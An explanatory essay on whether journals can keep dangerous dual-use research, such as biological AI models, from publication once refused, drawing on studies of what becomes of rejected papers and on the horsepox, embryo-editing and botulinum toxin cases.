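# When one journal refuses a dangerous paper: venue shopping and coordination among scientific publishers

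## What can a journal refuse, and where can the paper go next?

Venue shopping is the practice of submitting a refused paper to one outlet after another until one accepts it. Outlets include journals, conference proceedings and preprint servers, which are websites that post papers before peer review. Researchers often resubmit rejected papers, usually for good reasons, since a paper too narrow for one journal may suit another's readers. Resubmission becomes a security problem when the first journal refused the paper because its contents could help someone do serious harm. In September 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) met publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to discuss research of this kind. WHO's report of the meeting, *Governance of dual-use research*, lists "alternative publication routes" as a source of vulnerability.

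### From manuscript to decision

A hypothetical university group has trained a biological AI model, which is an AI model that learns from biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, to make predictions or designs. The group trained theirs on genome sequences, including those of viruses. They write a manuscript on how they built the model and how well it performs, and submit it to a leading journal.

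*Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (Skipper, 2021), by Nature's editor-in-chief, describes how Nature and its sister journals handle submissions. A staff editor with research experience first reads the manuscript and weighs how new the work is and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, while support staff check ethics and conflicts of interest. If the claims look weak, the editor rejects the manuscript. Otherwise the editor picks two or three outside researchers to review it, or more if it spans several disciplines, as a paper on AI and virology would. Several rounds of revision usually follow, and the editors decide whether to publish after considering the reviewers' advice.

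Other journals leave much of this work to academics who serve on an editorial board while doing their own research. PLOS, a nonprofit publisher, gives its board members a list of problems that may require them to pause the review and contact the journal office. The list includes possible misuse of the research.

A journal has its own editors, subject and reputation. Its publisher is the company or society that owns it, and the largest publishers own thousands of titles. Editors choose the papers, but the publisher writes much of the ethics policy they work under. Springer Nature, which owns Nature, uses the same wording on dual-use research on the website of its Springer imprint and in the *Editorial Policies* of Palgrave, an imprint better known for the humanities and social sciences. A publisher can therefore change the rule for all its titles, but nobody can change it for the whole industry.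 According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), there is no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of such work, and many journals voluntarily check for it, but unevenly.

### When the objection is misuse

Suppose the reviewers like the paper, but one of them warns the editor that the model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The editor must then judge whether this is dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) quotes the US National Institutes of Health definition, which covers only misuse that can be reasonably anticipated on current understanding and that poses a significant threat with broad consequences. These limits matter because almost any finding in biology could conceivably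 be misused.

A security refusal is an editor's decision not to publish a paper because of its risk of misuse, rather than its quality or fit. Under Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the publisher may take expert advice and may send the manuscript through a separate peer review that looks only at this risk. It declines the paper if the risk outweighs the benefit, which it expects to happen "only very rarely". It also keeps the right to correct, retract or remove work it has already published.

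The policy applies this test to papers otherwise considered fit to publish. So an author who receives a security refusal late in the process has a sound paper that reviewers have just helped to improve. A rival editor would have all the usual reasons to want it, unlike a paper rejected as shoddy.

In the United States, government policy gives the editor little guidance. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier policy on dual-use research with a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which works mainly through federal funding. It bars funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of several listed ways. The prohibition doesn't cover purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules do apply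 once a funding proposal includes plans to make such a design in the laboratory. The policy has one short paragraph on publication, which suggests that outlets "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential gain-of-function work. The imagined group has done only computational work, so the editor has to decide without help from the policy.

### The paper, the code and data, and the weights

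The editor can refuse only the paper, meaning the text and figures describing what the group did and how well it worked. The group has also produced other things, and it can release or withhold each of them separately.

Code lets another laboratory repeat the training or apply the method to a new problem, and data let it train or adapt its own model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues for keeping data open by default but restricting a narrow subset of newly created data that could give AI models worrying abilities.

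The weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. Training Evo 2, a model of DNA from the nonprofit Arc Institute and the chip company NVIDIA, took several months on more than 2,000 specialised processors, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

Because these things can be released separately, an editor has more choices than yes or no. Smith and Sandbrink point out that researchers increasingly keep code, data and protocols in dedicated repositories, so each can have its own level of access. Reviewers could see everything during peer review, and later readers would have to apply. Managed access means publishing the findings openly while giving sensitive data, code or weights only to vetted applicants. British researchers already use patient records this way,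 through a data service that screens both the applicant and the study plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a scale of access to models that begins with fully open weights. At the closed end, which is stricter than managed access, users send queries to a model on the developer's computers and never receive a copy. A journal can also publish a paper without its code, as Nature did in 2024 with AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting molecular structures.

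All of this assumes that the group has not yet posted anything, but in AI it often has. Evo 2 is a typical case. Its developers announced a preprint for 19 February 2025 and shared the code, training data and weights with it. Nature published the peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), online more than a year later, on 4 March 2026. By then people had downloaded the models over 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* anniversary post. As far as anyone knows, Nature had no security reason to refuse the paper, and the developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. But if the editors had refused it, they would have held back only a revised version of a text that had been public for a year, and the weights would have remained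 available.

The developers themselves could not have recalled the weights. They can delete their own upload, but other people hold copies and can post them again. An account called OneScience-Group, for example, hosts a 13.7-gigabyte Evo 2 repository on Hugging Face. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, says open weights need special care because their release is irrevocable and nobody controls access afterwards. Developers can train a chatbot to decline dangerous requests, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that biological models cannot decline anything because they have no representation of a user's intent. Most of the protection therefore has to come from controls outside the model, such as decisions about who may have it.

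Refusing the paper can still do some good after the weights have been released. It denies the work a famous journal's endorsement and readers, and it may keep experimental results added during review from being published. If the weights have not been released, the editor has much more leverage, because the authors may accept managed access to get published.

### Where the refused paper can go

The imagined group still wants to publish after the refusal, but it cannot send the manuscript to five journals at once. *Overlapping Publications*, part of the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), tells authors not to submit the same manuscript to more than one journal simultaneously. Two journals might otherwise both claim the right to publish it, or both spend reviewers' and editors' time on it without knowing about each other. Journals outside medicine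 follow the same convention, which a group of scholars challenged in a 2024 antitrust suit against large publishers. The convention is hard to break unnoticed because, as the University of Queensland's *Understanding research ethics* warns students, software alerts editors to possible duplicates.

The rule slows venue shopping because a paper can go to only one journal at a time. If each journal took three months to refuse a paper, four refusals would delay it by a year. That delay helps when a field needs time to prepare a defence, but not when the material is already online.

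ICMJE requires authors to tell a journal about overlapping papers and preprints, but not about earlier rejections. The first journal will not warn the second either. Skipper writes that Nature does not discuss why it rejected a paper or even confirm that it received one, because authors and reviewers rely on that confidentiality. The second editor therefore sees the manuscript as a new submission. If nobody at that journal considers misuse, the paper is judged only on the usual criteria, and many papers that fail those at one journal pass at another.

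Manuscript transfer is the exception to this silence. A publisher offers to pass a rejected paper to another of its own journals, which saves the authors a fresh submission and can include the reviewers' reports. Publishers designed it for good papers submitted to the wrong journal, but it can also pass on a security concern, and the receiving journal may apply the same policy. If the authors go to a competitor instead, the new journal isn't told of the concern and isn't bound by the first publisher's policy.

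Conference proceedings, the collected papers of a meeting, carry as much prestige in computer science as journals do in biology. A group that works on AI models can therefore submit a refused paper to a conference, which has its own reviewers and a fixed deadline. Some proceedings come from the same publishers as the journals, and Palgrave's site lists its policies, including dual use, for "Journals and Proceedings" together. Many large AI conferences publish their own proceedings.

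A preprint is a paper posted publicly before peer review, so it doesn't have to wait for a journal's decision. Authors can post one before they submit to a journal or while the journal is deciding, and ICMJE does not treat it as prior publication that would bar the paper later. Smith and Sandbrink worried that preprints could remove whatever gatekeeping journals provide. They cited an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting. They also knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv, the main server for biology, had declined over public-health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv, a server that began in physics.

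The amount of sensitive material in preprints is hard to estimate. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword filter over 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025, which left 2,361. They then had the language model GPT-4.1 score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent, and it flagged 232 on at least one of 17 criteria. If those 1,000 are typical of the filtered set, roughly 1% of all the preprints would be flagged. This estimate is uncertain because experts did not check the scores at any significant scale, and GPT-4.1's scores were not consistent enough across repeated runs to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions on any of the criteria. A flag also means only that an abstract touches on a sensitive subject.

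Sharma and colleagues also complained that bioRxiv had not meaningfully updated its dual-use policy since the rise of generative AI. By October 2026, openRxiv, which runs bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, had published its position in *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026). It says that human experts screen possible dual-use research, including computational work, and that it sometimes decides a paper is better shared after peer review. The authors then have to go back to the journals, so the server's caution helps only if a journal checks the paper for misuse when it arrives.

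When one editor refuses a dangerous paper, outlets that the editor does not control may still publish it, so the refusal may only move the paper elsewhere. Publishers might be able to prevent this by coordinating, but they face a collective action problem, in which all would gain from acting together but each has reason not to act alone.

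## How often do rejected papers appear elsewhere?

The case for coordination depends partly on how often a refused paper gets published anyway. Security refusals are hard to count because publishers expect to make very few and keep rejections confidential. Ordinary rejections are easier to study, because researchers can take a list of manuscripts that a journal turned down some years earlier and search for the same work elsewhere. In most of these studies, other journals had published between half and four-fifths of the papers.

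### What became of the rejected papers

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Chew, in *Fate of manuscripts rejected for publication in the AJR* (1991), followed 254 manuscripts that the American Journal of Roentgenology, a radiology journal, had received in the first five months of 1986 and rejected. Chew searched MEDLINE, an index of medical journals, 45 to 54 months after the rejections and found 162 of the papers, or 64%, in 57 journals. The average gap between rejection and publication was 15 months, and it was longer for papers published in foreign journals or outside radiology.

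*Fate of manuscripts declined by the British journal of surgery* (Wijnhoven and Dejong, 2010) found almost the same rate. It tracked all 926 manuscripts that the journal rejected in 2006 by searching the medical database PubMed for each corresponding author's name two to three years later. Of the 926, 609 (65.8%) had been published, across 198 journals. *The outcome of manuscripts submitted to the American Journal of Ophthalmology* (Liesegang, Shaikh and Crook) found a lower share, with half of 1,444 manuscripts from 2002 and 2003 appearing in journals listed on PubMed, but that total includes some manuscripts that were withdrawn rather than rejected.

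Papers rejected by the most prestigious journals seem more likely to be published elsewhere. Siler and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the Annals of Internal Medicine, the British Medical Journal or The Lancet in 2003 and 2004. The three journals rejected 946 of them, and other journals published 757 of those (80%) within about ten years. Authors presumably send such journals their strongest work, so even the rejected papers are good. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* (Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2017) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that 94% of 1,021 manuscripts rejected by Angewandte Chemie, a leading chemistry journal, appeared in other journals more or less unchanged.

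By far the largest study, *Geographical Disparities in Navigating Rejection in Scientific Publications*, covers 126,000 submissions that 62 journals from the Institute of Physics's publishing company rejected between 2018 and 2022. Chen, Rider and colleagues built a program to recognise when a later article was the same work, and checked it against information from rejected authors. They found that 59.3% of the rejected papers eventually came out elsewhere.

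Computing is closer to the work of a group that builds biological AI models, and there the picture is less tidy. Casnici and colleagues looked for 456 manuscripts that the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation (JASSS), which publishes computer simulations of social processes, had rejected between 1997 and 2011. They searched Google Scholar for each title together with its corresponding author, then for the longer words of the title, and finally searched the wider web for similar titles. This turned up 183 papers, or 40%. (They write in their abstract that most of the manuscripts came out elsewhere, but their own count doesn't support that.)

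The best evidence from AI concerns NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the 2014 meeting, searched for its 1,264 rejected papers seven years later (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). They looked in the index Semantic Scholar for similar titles by the same lead author. They found 54% of the rejected papers, but only 34% (427 papers) had gone through another journal or conference. Another 177 were only on arXiv, and 76 were PDFs posted elsewhere on the web.

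| Where the papers were rejected | Study | Number rejected | What the researchers looked for | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Journal of Roentgenology, 1986 | Chew | 254 | Article in a MEDLINE journal | 64% |
| British Journal of Surgery, 2006 | Wijnhoven and Dejong | 926 | Article in a PubMed journal | 66% |
| American Journal of Ophthalmology, 2002–03 | Liesegang and colleagues | 1,444, including withdrawals | Article in a PubMed journal | 50% |
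| Three leading medical journals, 2003–04 | Siler and colleagues | 946 | Article in another journal | 80% |
| 62 Institute of Physics journals, 2018–22 | Chen and colleagues | 126,000 | Publication elsewhere | 59% |
| JASSS, 1997–2011 | Casnici and colleagues | 456 | Any version online | 40% |
| NeurIPS, 2014 | Cortes and Lawrence | 1,264 | Any version online | 54% |

A recent figure for ICLR, another large AI conference, is much lower. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports that 71.2% of the 24,900 submissions ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2025 never reappeared on arXiv or in another indexed outlet. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Huang's data. Huang matched 77.1% of all ICLR submissions to a record in Semantic Scholar, so even if every unmatched paper was a reject, about two-thirds of the rejects had a record there. Some of those records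 may be of the ICLR submission itself, not a later publication. ICLR makes its submissions public, so anyone can read a rejected paper, and whether it reappears elsewhere matters little for security.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. Of the 456 rejected JASSS papers, 46 (10%) appeared in a journal listed in the Web of Science, a selective index. Counting every journal raises the total to 88 (19%), and including conference papers, book chapters and working papers raises it to 40%. Medical researchers who search only PubMed may therefore miss many rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Someone who wants to misuse a paper's contents can do so from a journal article or from a working paper on a website, though the working paper is a poor substitute for most other purposes.

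The share of rejected papers found elsewhere also depends on how long the search continues. *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine* reports one of the lower medical figures. It searched in February 2015 for 983 articles that the journal had rejected in 2013 and found 49.3% of them. Most medical studies report average delays of more than a year, so some of the missing papers were probably still under review. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* gives a year-by-year count for 331 articles rejected by the Journal of General Internal Medicine. Other journals had published 201 of them (61%) by the end of 2006 and 243 (73%) by 2009.

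Some rejected papers reappear under a new title. In the JASSS study, the final search for similar titles found 52 papers that the two earlier searches had missed, more than a quarter of the total. Others change so much that nobody could recognise them, and Casnici and colleagues suspect this happened to some of their 273 missing manuscripts. All these gaps make the published rates too low, so it is safer to read them as minimums.

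Researchers abandoned the rest of the missing papers, often for good reason. *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience* logs 47 of its author's own manuscripts that journals rejected between 2019 and 2023. Journals later published 36 of them, including three that appeared in the journal that had first rejected them. The author gave up on nine, six of them because reviewers had found flaws in the method that no revision could fix.

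Casnici and colleagues warn that the medical findings may not hold in computer science or the social sciences, where proceedings and books matter more and papers take longer routes to publication. Chen and colleagues found that authors at Western institutions were 6.7% more likely than others to publish a rejected paper elsewhere, although reviewers had rated the work about equally. When they succeeded, they also published about 23 days sooner. Know-how, such as experience of publishing or of working with Western co-authors, seems to explain part of the difference. If so, a well-connected AI laboratory should find it easier than most to place a refused paper.

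### How papers move between journals

Tracing studies start from the papers one journal rejected. In 2012, Calcagno and colleagues started instead from published papers. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing, they took articles from 923 biology journals between 2006 and 2008 and asked the corresponding authors whether another journal had rejected the paper and, if so, which one. They used the answers to map how manuscripts moved between journals, with Nature and Science at the centre.

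Three-quarters of the published papers surveyed had come out in the first journal their authors tried. Most of the others had moved to a journal with a slightly lower impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its papers receive. The 75% probably overstates how often manuscripts in general succeed on the first try. Only 37% of the authors replied, and the survey left out manuscripts that were never published. The researchers also asked only about the last rejection, so their results don't show how many journals had rejected each paper.

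In a later survey, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked authors in 146 ecology journals for the full history of a paper and got 10,580 usable answers. About 65% of the papers had been published in the first journal they were sent to. Those rejected at least once had gone to 2.42 journals on average, including the one that accepted them. Only 3.4% of all the papers had been rejected by four or more journals. Authors seem to forget some rejections or prefer not to mention them. At the five journals for which Paine and Fox had independent figures, the rejection rates that authors reported were between 58% and 71% of the true ones. Even allowing for this, a rejected paper that ends up in print has usually needed only one or two further attempts.

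*How Important Is Editorial Gatekeeping?* (Krieger, Myers and Stern, 2025) examines the influence of editors at top biomedical journals. According to the economist Johan Fourie's summary in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026), it found that editorial discretion changes what gets published less than people often assume. That fits with the tracing studies, but it concerns what journals publish overall and doesn't measure how much later, or how much less prominently, a particular paper appears because one editor turned it down.

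### Would a dangerous paper fare differently?

Nearly all the papers in these studies were rejected for quality or fit. A sound paper refused as a hazard should be easier to publish elsewhere than the average rejected paper. At the Journal of General Internal Medicine, articles rejected after review were 1.5 times as likely to appear elsewhere as those rejected without review. At Angewandte Chemie, rejected papers were more likely to reach a journal with a higher impact factor if the reviewers had no complaints about the importance of the work or its design. A paper refused on security grounds at the end of peer review has both advantages. Its chances of publication may be closer to the 80% in Siler's study, or even the 94% at Angewandte Chemie, than to the 59% at the physics journals.

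Peer review is also unpredictable enough that resubmitting a rejected paper can be worthwhile. At NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other did. If judgements about misuse vary as much as judgements about quality, authors have a fair chance of finding an editor who sees no problem.

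Poor fit stops being a problem when a paper moves to a more suitable journal, but a method that could help someone cause an outbreak is equally dangerous wherever it appears. If the next editor notices the danger, a second refusal is more likely than it would be for an ordinary rejected paper. The chance of a second refusal therefore depends heavily on whether editors tend to share such worries, which the tracing studies cannot show.

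In *Our Censored Journals* (2008), the psychiatrist David Healy collected cases in which editors seemed to have held back articles because they feared the consequences, sometimes on their lawyers' advice. Different journals treated the same article quite differently. This evidence is indirect because the editors were worried about trouble for their journals rather than harm to the public, and Healy chose the cases to make an argument. Still, they show that one editor's fear of consequences need not stop another from publishing the same article.

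The next editor can't learn much from an earlier rejection either, even if the authors mention it. Editors at Science turn away about 80% of submissions before peer review, according to the University of Vermont's account of a study of the journal's records, so most good papers that reach a second journal have already been rejected. Fourie makes a similar point about papers that a journal rejects only because it has run out of reviewers. Nobody has judged them, so the rejection is no evidence that they are bad. A security refusal is no evidence of poor quality either, and an editor who hears only that another journal rejected the paper will not guess that security was the reason.

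Authors might also respond to a security refusal by removing the dangerous part, so a refusal might make a paper safer even if it fails to stop it. Casnici and colleagues describe a study in which researchers compared 101 later publications of papers rejected by the Journal of the American Academy of Dermatology with the original reviewers' advice. In 82% of cases, the authors had adopted at least one suggestion. This is encouraging, but fixing a weakness that reviewers found helps authors at the next journal, while cutting a detail that makes the paper more useful could hurt their chances. Authors whose papers Angewandte Chemie rejected mostly changed very little.

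### What one refusal costs the author

Delay is the easiest drawback of rejection to measure. Papers in the medical studies typically took 14 to 18 months to go from rejection to publication, but the rejection didn't cause all of that delay, since accepted papers also have to wait for revision and printing. Two studies give closer estimates of the extra delay. In Paine and Fox's survey, each rejection added 234 days, or nearly eight months. Articles rejected by the Journal of General Internal Medicine came out 8.8 months later on average than those it accepted. A single rejection therefore seems to delay publication by about eight months, though if a preprint has been posted, the delay affects only the journal version.

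Rejected papers also usually end up in less prestigious journals. In ecology, authors took 78% of rejected manuscripts to a journal with a lower impact factor. Only 14 of the 609 papers that Wijnhoven and Dejong found had moved to a more prestigious journal. But the difference in prestige is often small, as Calcagno's map showed, and a paper refused by one famous journal may well appear in another.

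The effect on readership is harder to measure. Liesegang and colleagues found that rejected papers tended to appear in journals with fewer readers. *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (Physics Today, 2014) notes that the 62 papers accepted in Siler's study drew more citations on average than the 757 published elsewhere. Paine and Fox found that only 3.8% of rejected papers were later cited more than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the journal from the quality of the paper, because editors were trying to reject weaker papers. Paine and Fox add that researchers tend to cite articles from prominent journals more, regardless of the articles' merits.

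The two surveys give conflicting results for papers published in the same journal. Calcagno and colleagues found that previously rejected papers received slightly more citations than those accepted at the first attempt. In the ecology survey, papers that had moved to a journal of similar standing received 16% fewer citations than those with no earlier rejection. Neither result suggests that rejection alone greatly reduces a paper's readership.

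Rejection may do very little to keep the most important papers from readers. The 14 most-cited papers in Siler's study had all been rejected by at least one of the three journals, 12 of them without peer review. A landmark AI-biology paper could easily find readers after a rejection too, particularly if people want to use the model it describes.

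## What happened to papers refused as dangerous or unethical?

Editors have rarely refused a paper as dangerous, and only a handful of cases are on public record. In 2012 Patrone, Resnik and Chin published a survey of 127 chief editors of life-science journals in 27 countries. Only 11 had experience of reviewing a paper for biosecurity, and none had ever refused one on those grounds. Harris (2016), a security researcher at the University of Maryland, testified to the US National Academies that just 11 of the editors surveyed said their journal had a written policy on dual-use research, and that nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans for one. About three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity, but most had either never received a dangerous paper or never recognised one.

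The survey missed at least one editor with a different experience. In *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, Nightingale recalls telling an international meeting in 2008 about two manuscripts her journal had rejected over security. The editor rejected one, on smallpox, because its author would not change it enough, and it was later published elsewhere. The other modelled anthrax attacks, and neither Nightingale nor Harris mentions any later publication. Looking back in 2016 over more than a decade, Harris knew of no other such rejections.

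Even journals that look for dangerous papers find few. Over five years, the 11 journals of the American Society for Microbiology received about 16,000 manuscripts, of which six raised dual-use concerns. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), who both served for nine years on the board that advises the US government on these papers, write in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that journals have almost always published them in full, typically after asking the authors for more about their safety measures. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, list several papers that editors or advisers eventually cleared, including work on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and the H5N1 bird-flu papers of 2012.

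Enough is on record to trace three more refused papers. One described making a relative of the smallpox virus. The other two reported gene editing in human embryos, and the objection to them concerned the ethics of the work rather than possible misuse of the results by others.

### The horsepox paper

In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his research associate Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta, assembled horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. The only official stocks of smallpox virus are in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Critics feared that a published account of making horsepox would help someone make smallpox. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New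 York company, had paid for the work because it hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine.

Evans told a WHO committee on smallpox research about the virus in November 2016. Two journals had rejected the manuscript by 7 July 2017, according to *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, a report by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American reprinted. In August 2017, Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* described both as leading scientific journals and predicted that the paper would probably be published anyway.

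Security concerns seem to have been part of the reason journals rejected the horsepox paper. NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) reported that at least one of the journals had noted that the paper would raise biosecurity concerns. Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefence programme at George Mason University, wrote in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) that other journals had rejected it at least partly over those risks. Neither account names the journals or quotes their letters, so it is unclear whether they would have rejected the paper over security alone.

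PLOS ONE then took the paper and sent it to the publisher's dual-use research committee. Its chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus expert who knew Evans well and served, as Evans had, on the WHO smallpox committee. NPR found that McFadden and about half a dozen colleagues discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside security experts. They decided unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. In a statement that Pandora Report reproduces, PLOS said the study relied on known methods and gave no new information that would specifically enable someone to create smallpox. The paper came out on 19 January 2018.

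PLOS ONE considered the paper's hazard and judged it acceptable, and specialists still disagree about that judgement. McFadden thought the technical advance fairly minor. Koblentz called the committee's statement misleading, since the team had solved several problems particular to this family of viruses. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, replied that talented scientists need no blueprint to extract what is already in the literature, and that few people have the training and facilities to use it. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that even if the advance was small, it was unwise to put the full details in one manuscript. Much of the dispute is about the effect of gathering scattered knowledge into a single tested procedure, which adds little for an expert in the field but could save a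 less experienced group a great deal of trial and error.

The benefits were also in doubt. The paper stated that the only known specimen of natural horsepox was unavailable for investigation. A month after publication, NPR reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a sample, and Evans acknowledged that the agency would have supplied it for research. He had worried that a forgotten restriction on the sample might obstruct a commercial vaccine. An editor weighing risks against benefits would have wanted to know about the sample, because it suggests that a laboratory could have studied horsepox as a vaccine without synthesising it.

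Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and several others wrote to the publisher to oppose publication. Ronald Atlas, a member of the PLOS committee, saw the letters only a few days before the paper appeared and told NPR that they would probably not have changed his opinion of the research. Inglesby concluded that journals are a poor last line of defence, because a paper that many refuse needs only one to accept it.

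### The embryo papers

In April 2015 Protein & Cell, a Chinese journal published with Springer, carried the first report of gene editing in human embryos. Junjiu Huang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou had used abnormally fertilised embryos that could not have developed into babies. Huang told Nature's news section that Nature and Science had both declined the paper, partly on ethical grounds, though this is only his account. According to the dates printed on the paper, Protein & Cell received it on 30 March and accepted it two days later.

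Protein & Cell's editors also had ethical concerns. In an accompanying editorial, they presented publication as a warning about the technology rather than an endorsement of it. An ethical concern can therefore lead one editor to refuse a paper and another to publish it as a warning to the field.

The manuscript by He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went further because it described edited embryos that had become children. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered in the hope of making them resistant to HIV, and told a scientific meeting in Hong Kong that he had submitted the results to a journal. A year later, MIT Technology Review published excerpts from the manuscript and reported that at least two journals, Nature and the American medical journal JAMA, had considered it. No journal appears to have published it.

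No journal published He Jiankui's manuscript, but much else worked against it besides ethical objections. He lost his university post, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Scientists who read the excerpts disputed the manuscript's central claims, so editors also had ordinary grounds for rejecting it. Much of the substance was already public, since the Hong Kong audience had seen slides of the data. The journals withheld the full text and the standing that comes with publication in a leading journal.

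### Why one refusal held and others failed

Within days of He Jiankui's announcement, scientists around the world and Chinese officials condemned his work. Any editor who then accepted the paper would have had to defend the decision to the whole field. Each editor had the same strong reason to refuse and could expect rivals to refuse as well, so they didn't need to consult one another.

The horsepox editors had no such signal. Virologists and security experts disagreed about how much the paper would help an attacker, and the letters of protest reached PLOS ONE's reviewers late. Editors could also find plenty of reassurance in Evans's credentials and the project's outside reviews. He had served on the WHO committee since 2001, his university had approved the project, and four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at the authors' request. Huang's paper divided opinion differently,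 since many scientists who opposed the birth of edited babies accepted research on embryos that could never become babies.

Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, which sponsored the work, told NPR that the company had no way to communicate with investors and partners without publishing. If regulators approved a horsepox vaccine, Tonix might also receive a US government voucher for faster review of another drug, and it could sell that voucher for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. A sponsor with that much at stake is unlikely to give up after two refusals. Lederman also pointed out that a patent application would make the work public anyway, so the method might not have stayed secret even if every journal had refused the paper.

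A restriction is much easier to maintain when the authors agree with it. In 2013 the Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers on what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The authors had raised concerns about the risk themselves, and the journal let them leave out the toxin's genetic sequence. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had cut material for security reasons. The authors had no reason to take the sequence to another journal, unlike the smallpox author in Nightingale's account, who refused to make the changes and went elsewhere.

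The toxin case also shows that a reasonable fear can be mistaken. Imperiale and Casadevall explain that later work found the available antitoxins did neutralise the toxin. Withholding the sequence had prevented other laboratories from checking this, and would also have slowed their work on a treatment if the threat had been real.

### What the refusals achieved

The refusals delayed the horsepox paper somewhat. It appeared in PLOS ONE about six months after STAT reported two rejections, and review at any journal would have taken part of that time. An ordinary rejection delays a paper by about as long.

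The authors may have used some of the time to think about what to leave out. In July 2017 Evans told STAT that he was struggling with how much detail to include when he next submitted the paper, and did not want to give detailed instructions. Noyce and Evans later credited the government agencies with guiding the final version, but it did not satisfy the critics. *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, described the paper as a step-by-step account of the work. One protest letter had asked PLOS ONE to withhold some details at least until there had been a broader discussion, but the journal published the paper without one. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who also tried to stop publication, considered the request very reasonable.

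The refusals did little to limit public attention to the papers. Newspapers around the world covered Huang's paper, and Nature, which had reportedly declined it, named Huang among the ten people who mattered in science that year. The horsepox paper drew a critical editorial in the Washington Post.

The refusals' effect on editorial policy is harder to find. In October 2018 PLOS Pathogens, a sister journal of PLOS ONE, published a set of opinions on the horsepox case. Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, introduced the contributors, who included Noyce and Evans as well as two critics and the academic editor who had handled the paper. Inglesby asked PLOS to publish the committee's deliberations so that other editors could learn from them. He also wanted a national board to advise journals on such decisions, as did Imperiale and Casadevall. These were only proposals, and the original refusals had left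 the next editor with no rule to follow.

Nature's refusal of Huang's paper in 2015 did not become a general ban on gene-editing studies in human embryos. In 2017 the journal published two such studies, from teams led by researchers in the United States and Britain, so its editors did not object to all such work. The field had also had two years to debate the subject, including at an international summit in Washington in December 2015. Delay can be useful in an ethical dispute because people may agree on conditions under which the research is acceptable, but debate alone does not make a hazardous method safer.

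### The refusals nobody hears about

All of these cases are known because someone disclosed them. Evans and Huang told reporters about their rejections, a source gave MIT Technology Review the unpublished manuscript, and an editor described two refusals at a meeting. An author who abandons a paper after a security refusal has little reason to mention it, and the journal will not mention it either, so the known cases probably overstate how often refusal fails.

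The distortion could be large. Suppose editors refuse ten papers as dangerous, and three are published elsewhere while seven are abandoned. If the public learns about two of the published papers and one of the abandoned ones, refusal will appear to have failed in two cases out of three, when it actually failed in three out of ten.

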